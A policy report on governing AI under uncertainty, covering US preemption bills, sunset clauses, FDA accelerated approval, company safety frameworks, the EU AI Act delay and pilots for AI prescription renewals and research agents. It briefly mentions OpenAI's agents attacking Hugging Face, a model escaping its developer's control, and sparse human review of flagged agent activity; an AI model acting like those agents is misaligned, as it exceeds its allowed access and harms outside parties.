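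In Colorado, legal pressure ended a policy experiment before it began. The state's 2024 law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. The Justice Department and xAI sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled and before the law had taken effect, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices. As a result, nobody will find out whether the original duties would have reduced discrimination or how much they would have cost.

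In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In return, it would have imposed federal duties much like California's on developers of frontier models, and required the largest developers to undergo audits by licensed outside organisations.

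The sponsors changed the plan in July and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and openness about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) mentions no end date for this restriction. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

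On 19 November Trahan's office published another summary of the bill, in which the federal rules would become a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. The full text is not yet public. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a House that Democrats control.

### One national rule or many state ones

Companies that want a national rule complain that AI laws differ from state to state. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. The revenue figure depends on his own assumptions,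 and if the effect on adoption were half as large, the total saving would be nearly halved.

The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The June draft would have left most of them in place. It would have overridden laws aimed at frontier developers, which only a few states have and which closely resemble one another, as well as a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The burden of complying with 131 laws is therefore a poor argument for a bill that would displace only a few of them.

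There are better arguments for a national rule. A model that escapes its developer's control doesn't stay in one state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and national laboratories that no state can match. The June draft would also have produced better evidence on near misses than California's law does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not require.

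Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has a poor record of acting on technology. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call. Some conservatives also object. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

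The traditional argument for letting states make their own rules is that they can learn from each other. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. The argument works well for rules on how people use AI. If Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions and Nevada doesn't, researchers can compare patients in the two states.

Letting states try different rules works less well for frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so if California makes it add a safeguard, people in Texas probably get the safeguard too. That would leave no group without the rule for comparison. Researchers also can't compare rates of AI catastrophe between states, because there haven't been any catastrophes. And an accident at a laboratory in a permissive state could put the rest of the country at risk.

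States can compare how well their reporting rules work. If California and New York received reports of the same incidents, officials could see whether New York's shorter deadline produced earlier warnings or just less informative reports. Both laws will start producing results in 2027. A federal bar on state rules that began soon afterwards would end this comparison after a few months, so Congress would do well to let the comparison run for at least a year.

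### What each version would leave behind

| Proposal | State rules it would stop | Evidence it would collect | If nobody acts later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on rules, 2025 | Most AI rules, for ten years (later five) | None required | States may regulate again |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Audits every six months, incident reports, published safety frameworks | States may regulate again, and federal duties continue |
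| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas, with no stated end | Yearly audits with redacted reports published, incident reports, continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | States stay barred |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | Full text not yet public | Stricter state rules continue |

The 2025 proposal would have repeated the mistake of the spaceflight law. After ten years, Congress would have had no record of how any American rule had worked, and could have drawn only on what companies chose to publish and some lessons from Europe.

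The June draft is much better, but its timing is poor. Each company's first audit would be due within a year of enactment, with another every six months after that. If an evaluator needed six months to study the audits and Congress needed another six to legislate, Congress could use only those from the first two years, or three rounds for each company. At the UN panel's estimated rate of progress, the tasks AI can do would become at least 35 times as complex over the three years, so the first round would describe very different systems from those in use by the end.

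The money might also run out before the deadline. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists $100 million a year for the federal centre that would license the auditors and receive their reports, but only for 2027 to 2029. If those are fiscal years, the funding would end in September 2029. A bar enacted in early 2027 would lapse in early 2030, so the centre could be without money just when Congress needed its advice. The summary also describes the money as "authorized", which means Congress would still have to vote separately to provide it.

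Nobody would have had the job of judging whether the bar on state laws had worked. The draft orders a report on federal rules that burden AI innovation, but no equivalent report on harms that states could have prevented. Courts might also have spent much of the three years deciding what the bar covered. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a state law on chatbots might require changes to how a company trains or tests a model, and that it is unclear whether such a requirement regulates use or development.

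The FRONTIER Act would probably produce more usable evidence than the June draft. The public could read the audits in redacted form, and GAO would report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry, which matters because developers hire them. But the Act sets no end date for its bar on state rules, so Congress would have no obligation to act on the findings. Combining the FRONTIER Act's audits and reports with the June draft's deadline would make sense.

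The bill does handle time limits well in another section, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding about the risk. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it. These rules protect developers from forgotten orders and require officials to look at the evidence again before extending one. However, if officials failed to renew an order in time, it could expire while the danger remained.

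### A checklist for drafting an expiry date

Legislators who want an expiry date to produce evidence should settle the following points before they pass the law.

- Decide what happens if the legislature deadlocks, and choose the default that would do the least damage. A useful safety duty shouldn't vanish because of a fight over something else, as Texas's medical board nearly did. It may be better to let the duty continue temporarily while a review is overdue.
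- Work backwards from the evidence to find the date. If data collection takes a year to set up, two years of results are the minimum, the review takes six months and the legislature needs a year, the total is four and a half years. If that is too long for a fast-moving technology, start collecting sooner.
- Where experience may be slow to arrive, tie the review to events as well as to the calendar. A spaceflight law could have ordered one after 30 flights or eight years, whichever came first.
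- Make companies report from the first day, including their near misses and how much they use the technology. Fund the people who receive the reports until after the expiry date.
- Name an evaluator who doesn't depend on the companies or on the agency under review, and have the results published at least a year before the law expires.
- Write down at the start which findings would justify renewal, change or repeal. If nobody can define "ready", the learning period has no natural end.
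- Make renewal depend on a new finding and limit how long it can last. A legislature can't stop its successors from slipping an extension into a budget bill, but it can adopt procedural rules that require a separate vote, which at least makes skipping one conspicuous.
- During a moratorium on rules, let officials draft rules and consult on them, so that they can act soon after it ends. Let them act earlier if there is a serious accident or near miss.
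- State what happens on the day after expiry to existing state laws, unfinished investigations and the data. A later legislature may want the records even if it doesn't want the law.

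## Adaptive regulation: rules with planned revision

If a law expires and legislators can't agree on a replacement, they lose all of it. They can avoid this by keeping it in force and deciding in advance how officials will revise it as evidence arrives. The National Institutes of Health did this with its recombinant DNA guidelines from 1978, which is why the polyoma results could still affect them. Other American agencies have often promised to review their rules but have seldom done so.

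### Planned adaptation and why it is rare

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US federal programmes that revise rules deliberately instead of waiting for a disaster or a change of government. They counted a programme as "planned adaptation" only if the government had committed in advance to re-evaluate a rule from scratch and made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that purpose. In the programmes that qualified, the body that weighed the evidence was separate from the one that had the power to change the rule.

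The researchers began with 32 initiatives and ended with five. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the initiative, or because it involved only minor changes. Six of these dropped initiatives were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies had changed rules without studying their effects, or had studied the effects but left the rules as they were. The road-safety agency NHTSA, for example, published a series of reports on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule adjusted as a result.

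The five remaining programmes dealt with air pollution, transport safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, a committee of outside specialists checks the summary, and other officials then consider whether to change the limits.

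For particulates, tiny airborne particles such as soot, Congress also paid for research to inform the coming reviews. The first limit covered particles of nearly all sizes. When studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates implying that particulate controls produced about two thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. The EPA still missed its five-year deadlines, and it started several reviews only after opponents took it to court.

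Aviation rules are revised in response to investigations, not on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil air accident, and it also studies near misses. It can't change rules itself, but the authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics had accused the manufacturer and the regulator of resisting the board's advice. California had no comparable team of investigators when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so its Attorney General had to rely on subpoenas.

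In the most prominent programmes, the pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agency. Agencies have little money to re-examine old rules, and they worry about looking indecisive or having to enforce a rule they may soon drop. Companies may prefer a bad rule that stays the same to a better one that keeps changing, while campaigners may fear that companies will outspend them each time a rule is reopened. But permanent rules discourage learning, because few people want to fund research on a question that officials consider closed.

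IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) describes a later conference where researchers explored adaptive regulation for three newer technologies: self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Selling medicines before the evidence is complete

Accelerated approval of medicines is the best-measured example of allowing a product now and learning about it later. A company normally has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine helps patients live longer or feel better. Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to approve a medicine for a serious disease based on a surrogate, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA can grant regular approval if the trial succeeds or withdraw approval for that use if it fails.

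Some patients have benefited greatly from accelerated approval. Pembrolizumab, now a standard treatment for several cancers, first reached people with advanced melanoma this way. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the solid-tumour drugs studied had improved outcomes compared with existing treatments. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because most of the researchers work for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs, and patients who get a new drug in ordinary practice may differ from those who don't.

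Many of the trials that companies owed came late or not at all. According to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, nearly half of the uses that received the FDA's accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. That figure overstates the problem because it includes recent approvals whose trials were not yet due. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete trials, and 35 of those were past their original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs with overdue trials.

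Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in JAMA in 2024 on what happened to 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, all of which had had more than five years to produce an answer:

| Result by 2023 | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |

The confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA therefore gave regular approval to some drugs without that evidence, often because they had delayed tumour growth. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists this reliance on a second surrogate among the main criticisms of the programme, along with late trials and slow withdrawals. A trial can finish on time without showing whether the drug helps patients live longer or better.

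Trials with good results also tend to finish sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials showing a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.34 years to complete, compared with 3.91 years for the others. This may be partly because large effects show up sooner, but a company that doubts its drug also has less reason to hurry while it is earning money from sales. Regulators should therefore worry more about a product the longer its trial is overdue.

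Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long a mistake can last. The FDA approved it in 2011. American women could then get the drug from their doctors, so few wanted to join a trial in which they might get a placebo, and about three quarters of the participants came from other countries. In 2019, the trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but the manufacturer fought the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

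### The 2022 reform

Congress strengthened the programme in December 2022. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, while patients still have a reason to join. By the date of approval, the FDA must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA publishes information from those reports. A company that doesn't pursue its trial with due diligence breaks the law.

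Congress also replaced the withdrawal hearing with a shorter procedure. The company still gets an explanation, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy, and a chance to appeal in writing. The FDA first completed this procedure with Pepaxto, a cancer drug whose confirmatory trial had raised concerns that it might shorten patients' lives. The procedure took about seven months from the proposal to the final decision in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. This comparison somewhat overstates the reform's effect, because Pepaxto's manufacturer had already stopped selling the drug in the United States and so had less to lose.

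The reform's requirement to start trials early would not have helped much with Makena, whose trial had already started when the FDA approved the drug. The FDA can also still accept a surrogate in the confirmatory trial. It is too early to compare completion rates before and after 2022, since even successful trials typically take more than two years.

Accelerated approval works as well as it does because doctors can count deaths and growing tumours within a few years, and because the FDA can take a drug off the market. A government could use the same approach for an AI system that reads medical scans. The approach would work very badly for publishing a model's weights, because publication cannot be undone.

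### If-then commitments in company safety frameworks

AI companies have planned for future evidence by building if-then commitments into their safety frameworks. These commitments let a company wait to pay for the strictest safeguards until a test shows that it needs them.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required the company to add protections against misuse and theft if a model could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

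The commitments did lead to some action. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, which include software that screens questions and answers for dangerous biology. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with making the company develop these tools. The company hadn't established that its model had crossed the threshold, but had decided to treat an unclear result as a positive one, which is a sensible default.

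Companies have also changed the commitments themselves:

| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stops tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers theft by employees with access to systems that handle the weights | Looser |
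| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind | Looser |

OpenAI's clause about rivals is openly a response to competition. The company attached conditions, including that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But a less careful competitor at most reduces the additional harm that OpenAI's model would do, and doesn't make the model itself safer.

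The changes on persuasion are harder to explain. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, and five months later Google DeepMind added a closely related danger to its own list. The two companies had access to much the same research but moved in opposite directions, which suggests that the evidence didn't settle the matter. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it had to meet that standard. The timing suggests that the company fitted the standard to the security it had, although protecting model weights from the people who work with them is difficult for any company.

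### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The change of February 2026 is the most important. Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an uncertain result persuaded hardly anyone.

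Anthropic's two other reasons were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that the company could not achieve the highest levels of protection alone. It cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

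Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, as Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the company had presented the old policy as unconditional and could easily have written that it depended on others if it meant that. This is a little too strong, because the October 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. But that exception was much narrower than dropping the pause altogether.

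One way to separate evidence from competition as reasons for the change is to ask whether the company would have made it without rivals. Ambiguous test results alone would not have justified removing the pause, since Anthropic's practice was to add safeguards when a result was unclear. It also had not found that the danger was smaller, as its models were coming closer to the thresholds. It had learned that others had not slowed down and that keeping the promise could be very expensive. A promise that a company can't keep protects nobody, but these facts make competition the better explanation for the end of the pause.

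Evidence does explain other parts of the new policy. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months and, in some circumstances, must have outsiders review them. METR made its criticisms of Anthropic's survey and monitoring, described earlier, in reviews of this kind. The new policy therefore produces more usable evidence than the old one but commits the company to do less in response. Many of the company's plans are now public goals that it grades itself on.

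The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company had reached *Version 3.4* by 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable for a new technology, but California's law still lets companies rewrite their commitments at any time, so outsiders can't rely on them.

### The EU postpones its high-risk duties

Governments also revise their commitments under pressure. The main product rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of a lift. Developers have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. Nine days before the first date, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the first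 date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

The official explanation, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that too little was ready. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that turn a vague duty such as "manage risks" into steps an engineer can follow. A company that meets them can presume it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated in 2026) reports that the bodies writing the standards missed their first two deadlines, in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026.

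The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several countries had not yet chosen an authority to enforce the rules, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

Supporters see the delay as a sensible response to experience. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, argued that it would give companies legal certainty and make Europe more competitive, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Without standards, a careful company might have paid for one way to comply and then had to replace it. Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

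Critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so they only give the EU more time. Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights objected that people would wait longer for protection when AI systems influence whether they get a job or a loan.

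The delay adapted the law to unfinished standards. The law's stated reasons don't include a finding that high-risk systems had become less dangerous, and officials had not seen the main duties in operation. They had good evidence that companies and authorities weren't ready, but the EU institutions and the standards bodies had caused much of that problem themselves. The delay also postpones learning, because a later review would need the records that developers would have had to keep.

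Another part of the same law responded to evidence of harm. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real women and children. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the scandal to a new ban on AI systems that make such images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal. The EU can therefore adapt quickly when the harm is visible and almost nobody defends the product.

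The European Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards and other support were available, and no later than the dates in the final law. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version resembled an if-then commitment and could have started the duties earlier, but companies would not have known the start date in advance. Only one standard was finished by October 2026, so the duties would probably have started at about the same time under either version.

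### Protecting the revision process

Each revision gives regulated companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they can afford to attend every meeting. In a letter about the AI standards, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most of the more than 200 participants. It defended this by pointing out that standards are highly technical, but people outside industry can also judge whether a standard protects them. The European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, received a complaint that the public could not see who sat on the committee, which interests they represented or what they had discussed.

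In a decision on standard-setting, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but stressed the importance of transparency. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the members' names and employers would be a cheap first step. Paying independent experts to attend, as the Commission already does for some, would help more.

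Separating the people who weigh the evidence from the people who change the rule also helps, but politicians can undo it. In 2018 the EPA's leaders disbanded its panel of outside experts on particulates. The former members met anyway and concluded that the limits were too weak, but the EPA kept them in 2020. A new administration tightened the main limit in 2024. To make such interference harder, legislators can fix in law how the experts are appointed, have them publish their advice before the decision, and require officials to explain any departure from it. When a company wants to loosen a commitment in its own framework, an outside reviewer could publish an opinion before the change takes effect, and the company would have to show that the danger is smaller or that another safeguard covers it.

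Revision can also be too slow. At the UN panel's estimated rate of progress, the tasks AI can do would become at least 380 times as complex during one of the EPA's five-year cycles. Even the Digital Omnibus, which legislators treated as urgent, took eight months, long enough for that complexity to increase twofold to fourfold. To keep up, a law can combine the event-based reviews suggested earlier with a power for officials to adjust technical details themselves. The AI Act already lets the Commission change the computing threshold for the most capable models. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

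Faster revision makes planning harder for businesses. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money that others saved by betting on a delay, and more companies may make that bet before December 2027. Legislators can reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance which parts of a rule may change and setting a minimum notice period, with an exception for urgent dangers. They could also require that any decision to postpone a duty be made at least six months before the duty starts. The FDA's approach since 2022 is a good model, because a company knows on the day of approval which trial it must complete, by when, and how it could lose the approval.

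Exempting existing products gives businesses more certainty, but it can turn a temporary delay into a permanent exemption. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Postponing the duties by 16 months therefore exempts many systems launched in that time, and gives companies a reason to launch before the new date. A final deadline for older systems would prevent the exemption from being permanent. The Act already sets one for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

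## Choosing and combining the options: two worked cases

A government choosing among these measures will want to know how long each took to produce evidence elsewhere, and whether anyone then used it. The table gives times in years from the start of each measure.

| Case | Measure | Years to usable evidence | What people learned | Did a later decision use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Moratorium, then revisable guidelines | 5 | Weakened bacteria carrying viral DNA posed little danger to mice | Yes, in small steps from 1979 |
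| British modified crops, from 1999 | Moratorium with field trials | 4 | How the crops' weedkillers affected wildlife | Yes, in 2004 |
| European modified crops, from 1998 | Moratorium | None in 6 | Very little about the crops | No |
| American virus research, from 2014 | Moratorium with a risk assessment | 2 | Which experiments added most risk | Yes, in 2017 |
| British fintech, from 2016 | Regulatory sandbox | 1 | What obstacles start-ups faced | Not documented |
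| British nanomaterials, from 2006 | Voluntary reporting | None in 2 | Very little about the materials | No |
| American nanomaterials, from 2008 | Voluntary reporting | 1 | Companies had left out about 90% of materials | Yes, in 2017 |
| French nanomaterials, from 2013 | Required reporting | Up to 7 | Which substances were on sale | Yes, by the European Chemicals Agency |
| American automated vehicles, from 2021 | Required reporting | Under 3 | Specific faults, but not crash rates | Yes, in investigations and a recall |
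| American spaceflight, from 2004 | Moratorium on rules | More than 11 | Signs of readiness, with no threshold | No, Congress extended the moratorium |
| American phone records, from 2001 | Sunset clause | 12, after a leak | Bulk collection had made no concrete difference | Yes, in 2015 |
| American air pollution | Adaptive regulation | Five-year cycles, often late | Which particles did most harm | Yes, repeatedly |
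| American medicines, from 1992 | Approval with later trials | Typically 2 to 4 per drug | Whether many of the drugs worked | Usually, sometimes years late |

Thirteen cases are too few to rank the measures. Only one is a sunset clause and only one is a moratorium on rules, and a measure may have failed because of the industry or the officials involved. The cases were also chosen because they were well recorded, which leaves out pilots that nobody wrote up, so the measures probably look more informative here than they usually are. Some of the dates are debatable. For example, counting from the 1976 guidelines instead of the 1974 halt would cut the figure for recombinant DNA to under three years.

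Most of these technologies also changed slowly. Modified beet changed little during the four years of the British trials. At the UN panel's estimated rate, the tasks AI can do would become more than 100 times as complex in the same time.

### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

The usual way to compare policies under uncertainty is to give each possible future a probability, average each policy's results and choose the policy with the highest average. This is called maximising expected value. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes accept that this method is the only logically consistent one when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can know the probabilities of the events that matter most in the long run, and that each side in a dispute will choose probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

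Their alternative is robust decision making, in which analysts look for a policy that does well enough in a wide range of futures, even if it is rarely the best. They assemble a large and varied set of plausible futures and try each policy in all of them. They then search for futures in which the most promising policy fails, adjust it and search again. Often they adjust it by adding a plan to revise the policy when new information arrives. They use probabilities late in the process, when they ask how different an estimate would have to be to change their choice of policy. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) mentions uses in water planning, energy and coastal protection.

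The earlier worked example illustrates the difference. Suppose the study during the halt detects 80% of hazards without false alarms, and people disagree about whether the chance of a hazard is 1%, 10% or 30%.

| Chance of a hazard | Allow now | Halt with the study | Ban for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 83 | 0 |
| 10% | 40 | 66 | 0 |
| 30% | −80 | 28 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall from the best choice | 108 | 11 | 94 |

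Someone who is sure the chance is 1% would maximise expected value by allowing the technology at once. If the chance were really 30%, allowing it at once would be 108 worse than the halt. The halt is never more than 11 worse than the best choice, so people could agree on it without first agreeing on the probability.

The next step is to look for futures in which the halt fails. If a foreign rival released the same technology, the halt would be at most 15 worse than allowing the technology, which is a fairly mild failure. Delay could do more harm: if it destroyed half of the benefit instead of a tenth, and the chance of a hazard was 1%, the halt would be about 50 worse. A government that chose the halt should therefore closely watch how much benefit is being lost to delay and be ready to end the halt early.

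Robust decision making depends on which futures the analyst chooses, so an analyst who includes enough disasters can make almost any precaution look wise. Lempert, Popper and Bankes say that a conclusion that holds in every future of a diverse set will also hold in the real one, but they admit elsewhere that no model can contain everything that might happen. The method shifts part of the argument from how likely a future is to whether it is plausible. That is still useful, because people can often agree that something might happen without agreeing on its probability.

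A reasonable minimum for AI policy is that rules remain usable whether progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates, as Xavier (2026) proposes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. Xavier hasn't tested this framework, but a government can easily check a plan against those three futures.

### Five questions about two uses of AI

Before choosing a measure, officials can ask five questions about the use of AI that worries them. Here are the answers for an AI system that renews prescriptions and for AI agents that do AI research inside a company.

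| Question | Renewing prescriptions | Doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be confined? | Mostly, because each mistake affects one patient | Perhaps not, because a flaw could spread to later models |
| Would a small trial reveal it? | Yes for common mistakes, no for rare ones | It could reveal weak safeguards, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
| Who holds the data? | The company, doctors and pharmacies | The developer |
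| How fast does the technology change? | The AI changes within months, but the medicines change slowly | Within months, and the agents speed it up |
| What happens if nobody acts? | Licensing law keeps the AI out | Companies carry on |

The last question affects how long officials can take to design a policy. If a state does nothing about AI prescribing, patients miss any benefits but face no new danger, so officials can take a few months to design a good pilot. With research agents, the companies set the limits themselves while officials design a policy.

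### An AI system that renews prescriptions

Utah has already piloted AI renewals, and another state could improve on its contract. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists performance measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them. It also doesn't call for measuring patient satisfaction until the third phase. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had no robust evidence of benefits because most of those measurements would come later.

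There may not be much time left to make them. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dates it to 6 January 2026, so it will expire in January 2027 unless the state has extended it. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months in.

A state starting afresh could combine a pilot, required reporting and an expiry date:

| Date | Step | Who is responsible |
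|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Publish the outcomes, pass mark and stopping rules | Health department, with the medical board |
| April to December 2027 | Assign 2,400 renewal requests at random to the AI or a clinician, with monthly reports from the company | A university hired by the department |
| January to March 2028 | Follow patients' refills, laboratory tests and hospital visits | The same university |
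| May 2028 | Publish the results | The same university |
| By September 2028 | Write a permanent rule, extend the pilot once or end it | Health department |
| 30 September 2028 | Permission expires if the department has not acted | Automatic |

The trial could realistically take nine months, since Doctronic received about 2,300 requests in its first nine. Independent doctors would judge the decisions blind, as suggested earlier for Utah. Suppose again that clinicians make a serious mistake in 2% of renewals. The AI would pass if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a rate two percentage points or more above theirs. An AI as good as the clinicians would pass about 94% of the time, while one that made serious mistakes twice as often would pass about 2.5% of the time.

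The state also needs a rule for stopping early. A doctor would check the AI's first 250 decisions before they took effect, and the pilot would stop if 11 or more contained serious mistakes. This rule would wrongly stop an AI that made serious mistakes as often as the clinicians about 1% of the time, but would stop one that made them three times as often almost 90% of the time.

The company would have to use the same version of the AI throughout, apart from urgent safety fixes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That might improve the service, but results collected before the change would no longer describe how the service performs.

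The health department should hold the budget and choose the evaluators. If two doctors each spent 15 minutes judging every decision, at $200 an hour, the evaluation would cost $240,000. The company couldn't pay that from its fees, because 1,200 renewals at Doctronic's price of $4 bring in only $4,800. If the permission expires, patients keep the medicines they have and go to a clinician for the next renewal, which is a tolerable inconvenience.

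A doctor on the medical board might refuse to start the trial until the AI can see every patient's health records. The doctor would be right to insist on this for blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, which are both on Utah's list. But the list also includes low-risk medicines such as vitamin D and laxatives. There is a good reason to start without records for those, since the trial would show how often missing records lead to a bad decision. The evaluators should also report mistakes separately for each class of drug, because a good average could hide a dangerous error rate in one class.

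The company might object that the plan is too slow. Doctronic's other founder told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost. On those figures, such difficulties would cause about 375 deaths a year in a state with 1% of the US population. If AI renewals prevented even a tenth of them, an unnecessary year's delay would lead to dozens of deaths. But nobody has shown that AI renewals prevent any deaths, so the trial should measure refills from the first day.

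### AI agents that do AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) separates this into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. People still make the most consequential decisions, but they review very little of the work. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people look at about 50 of them.

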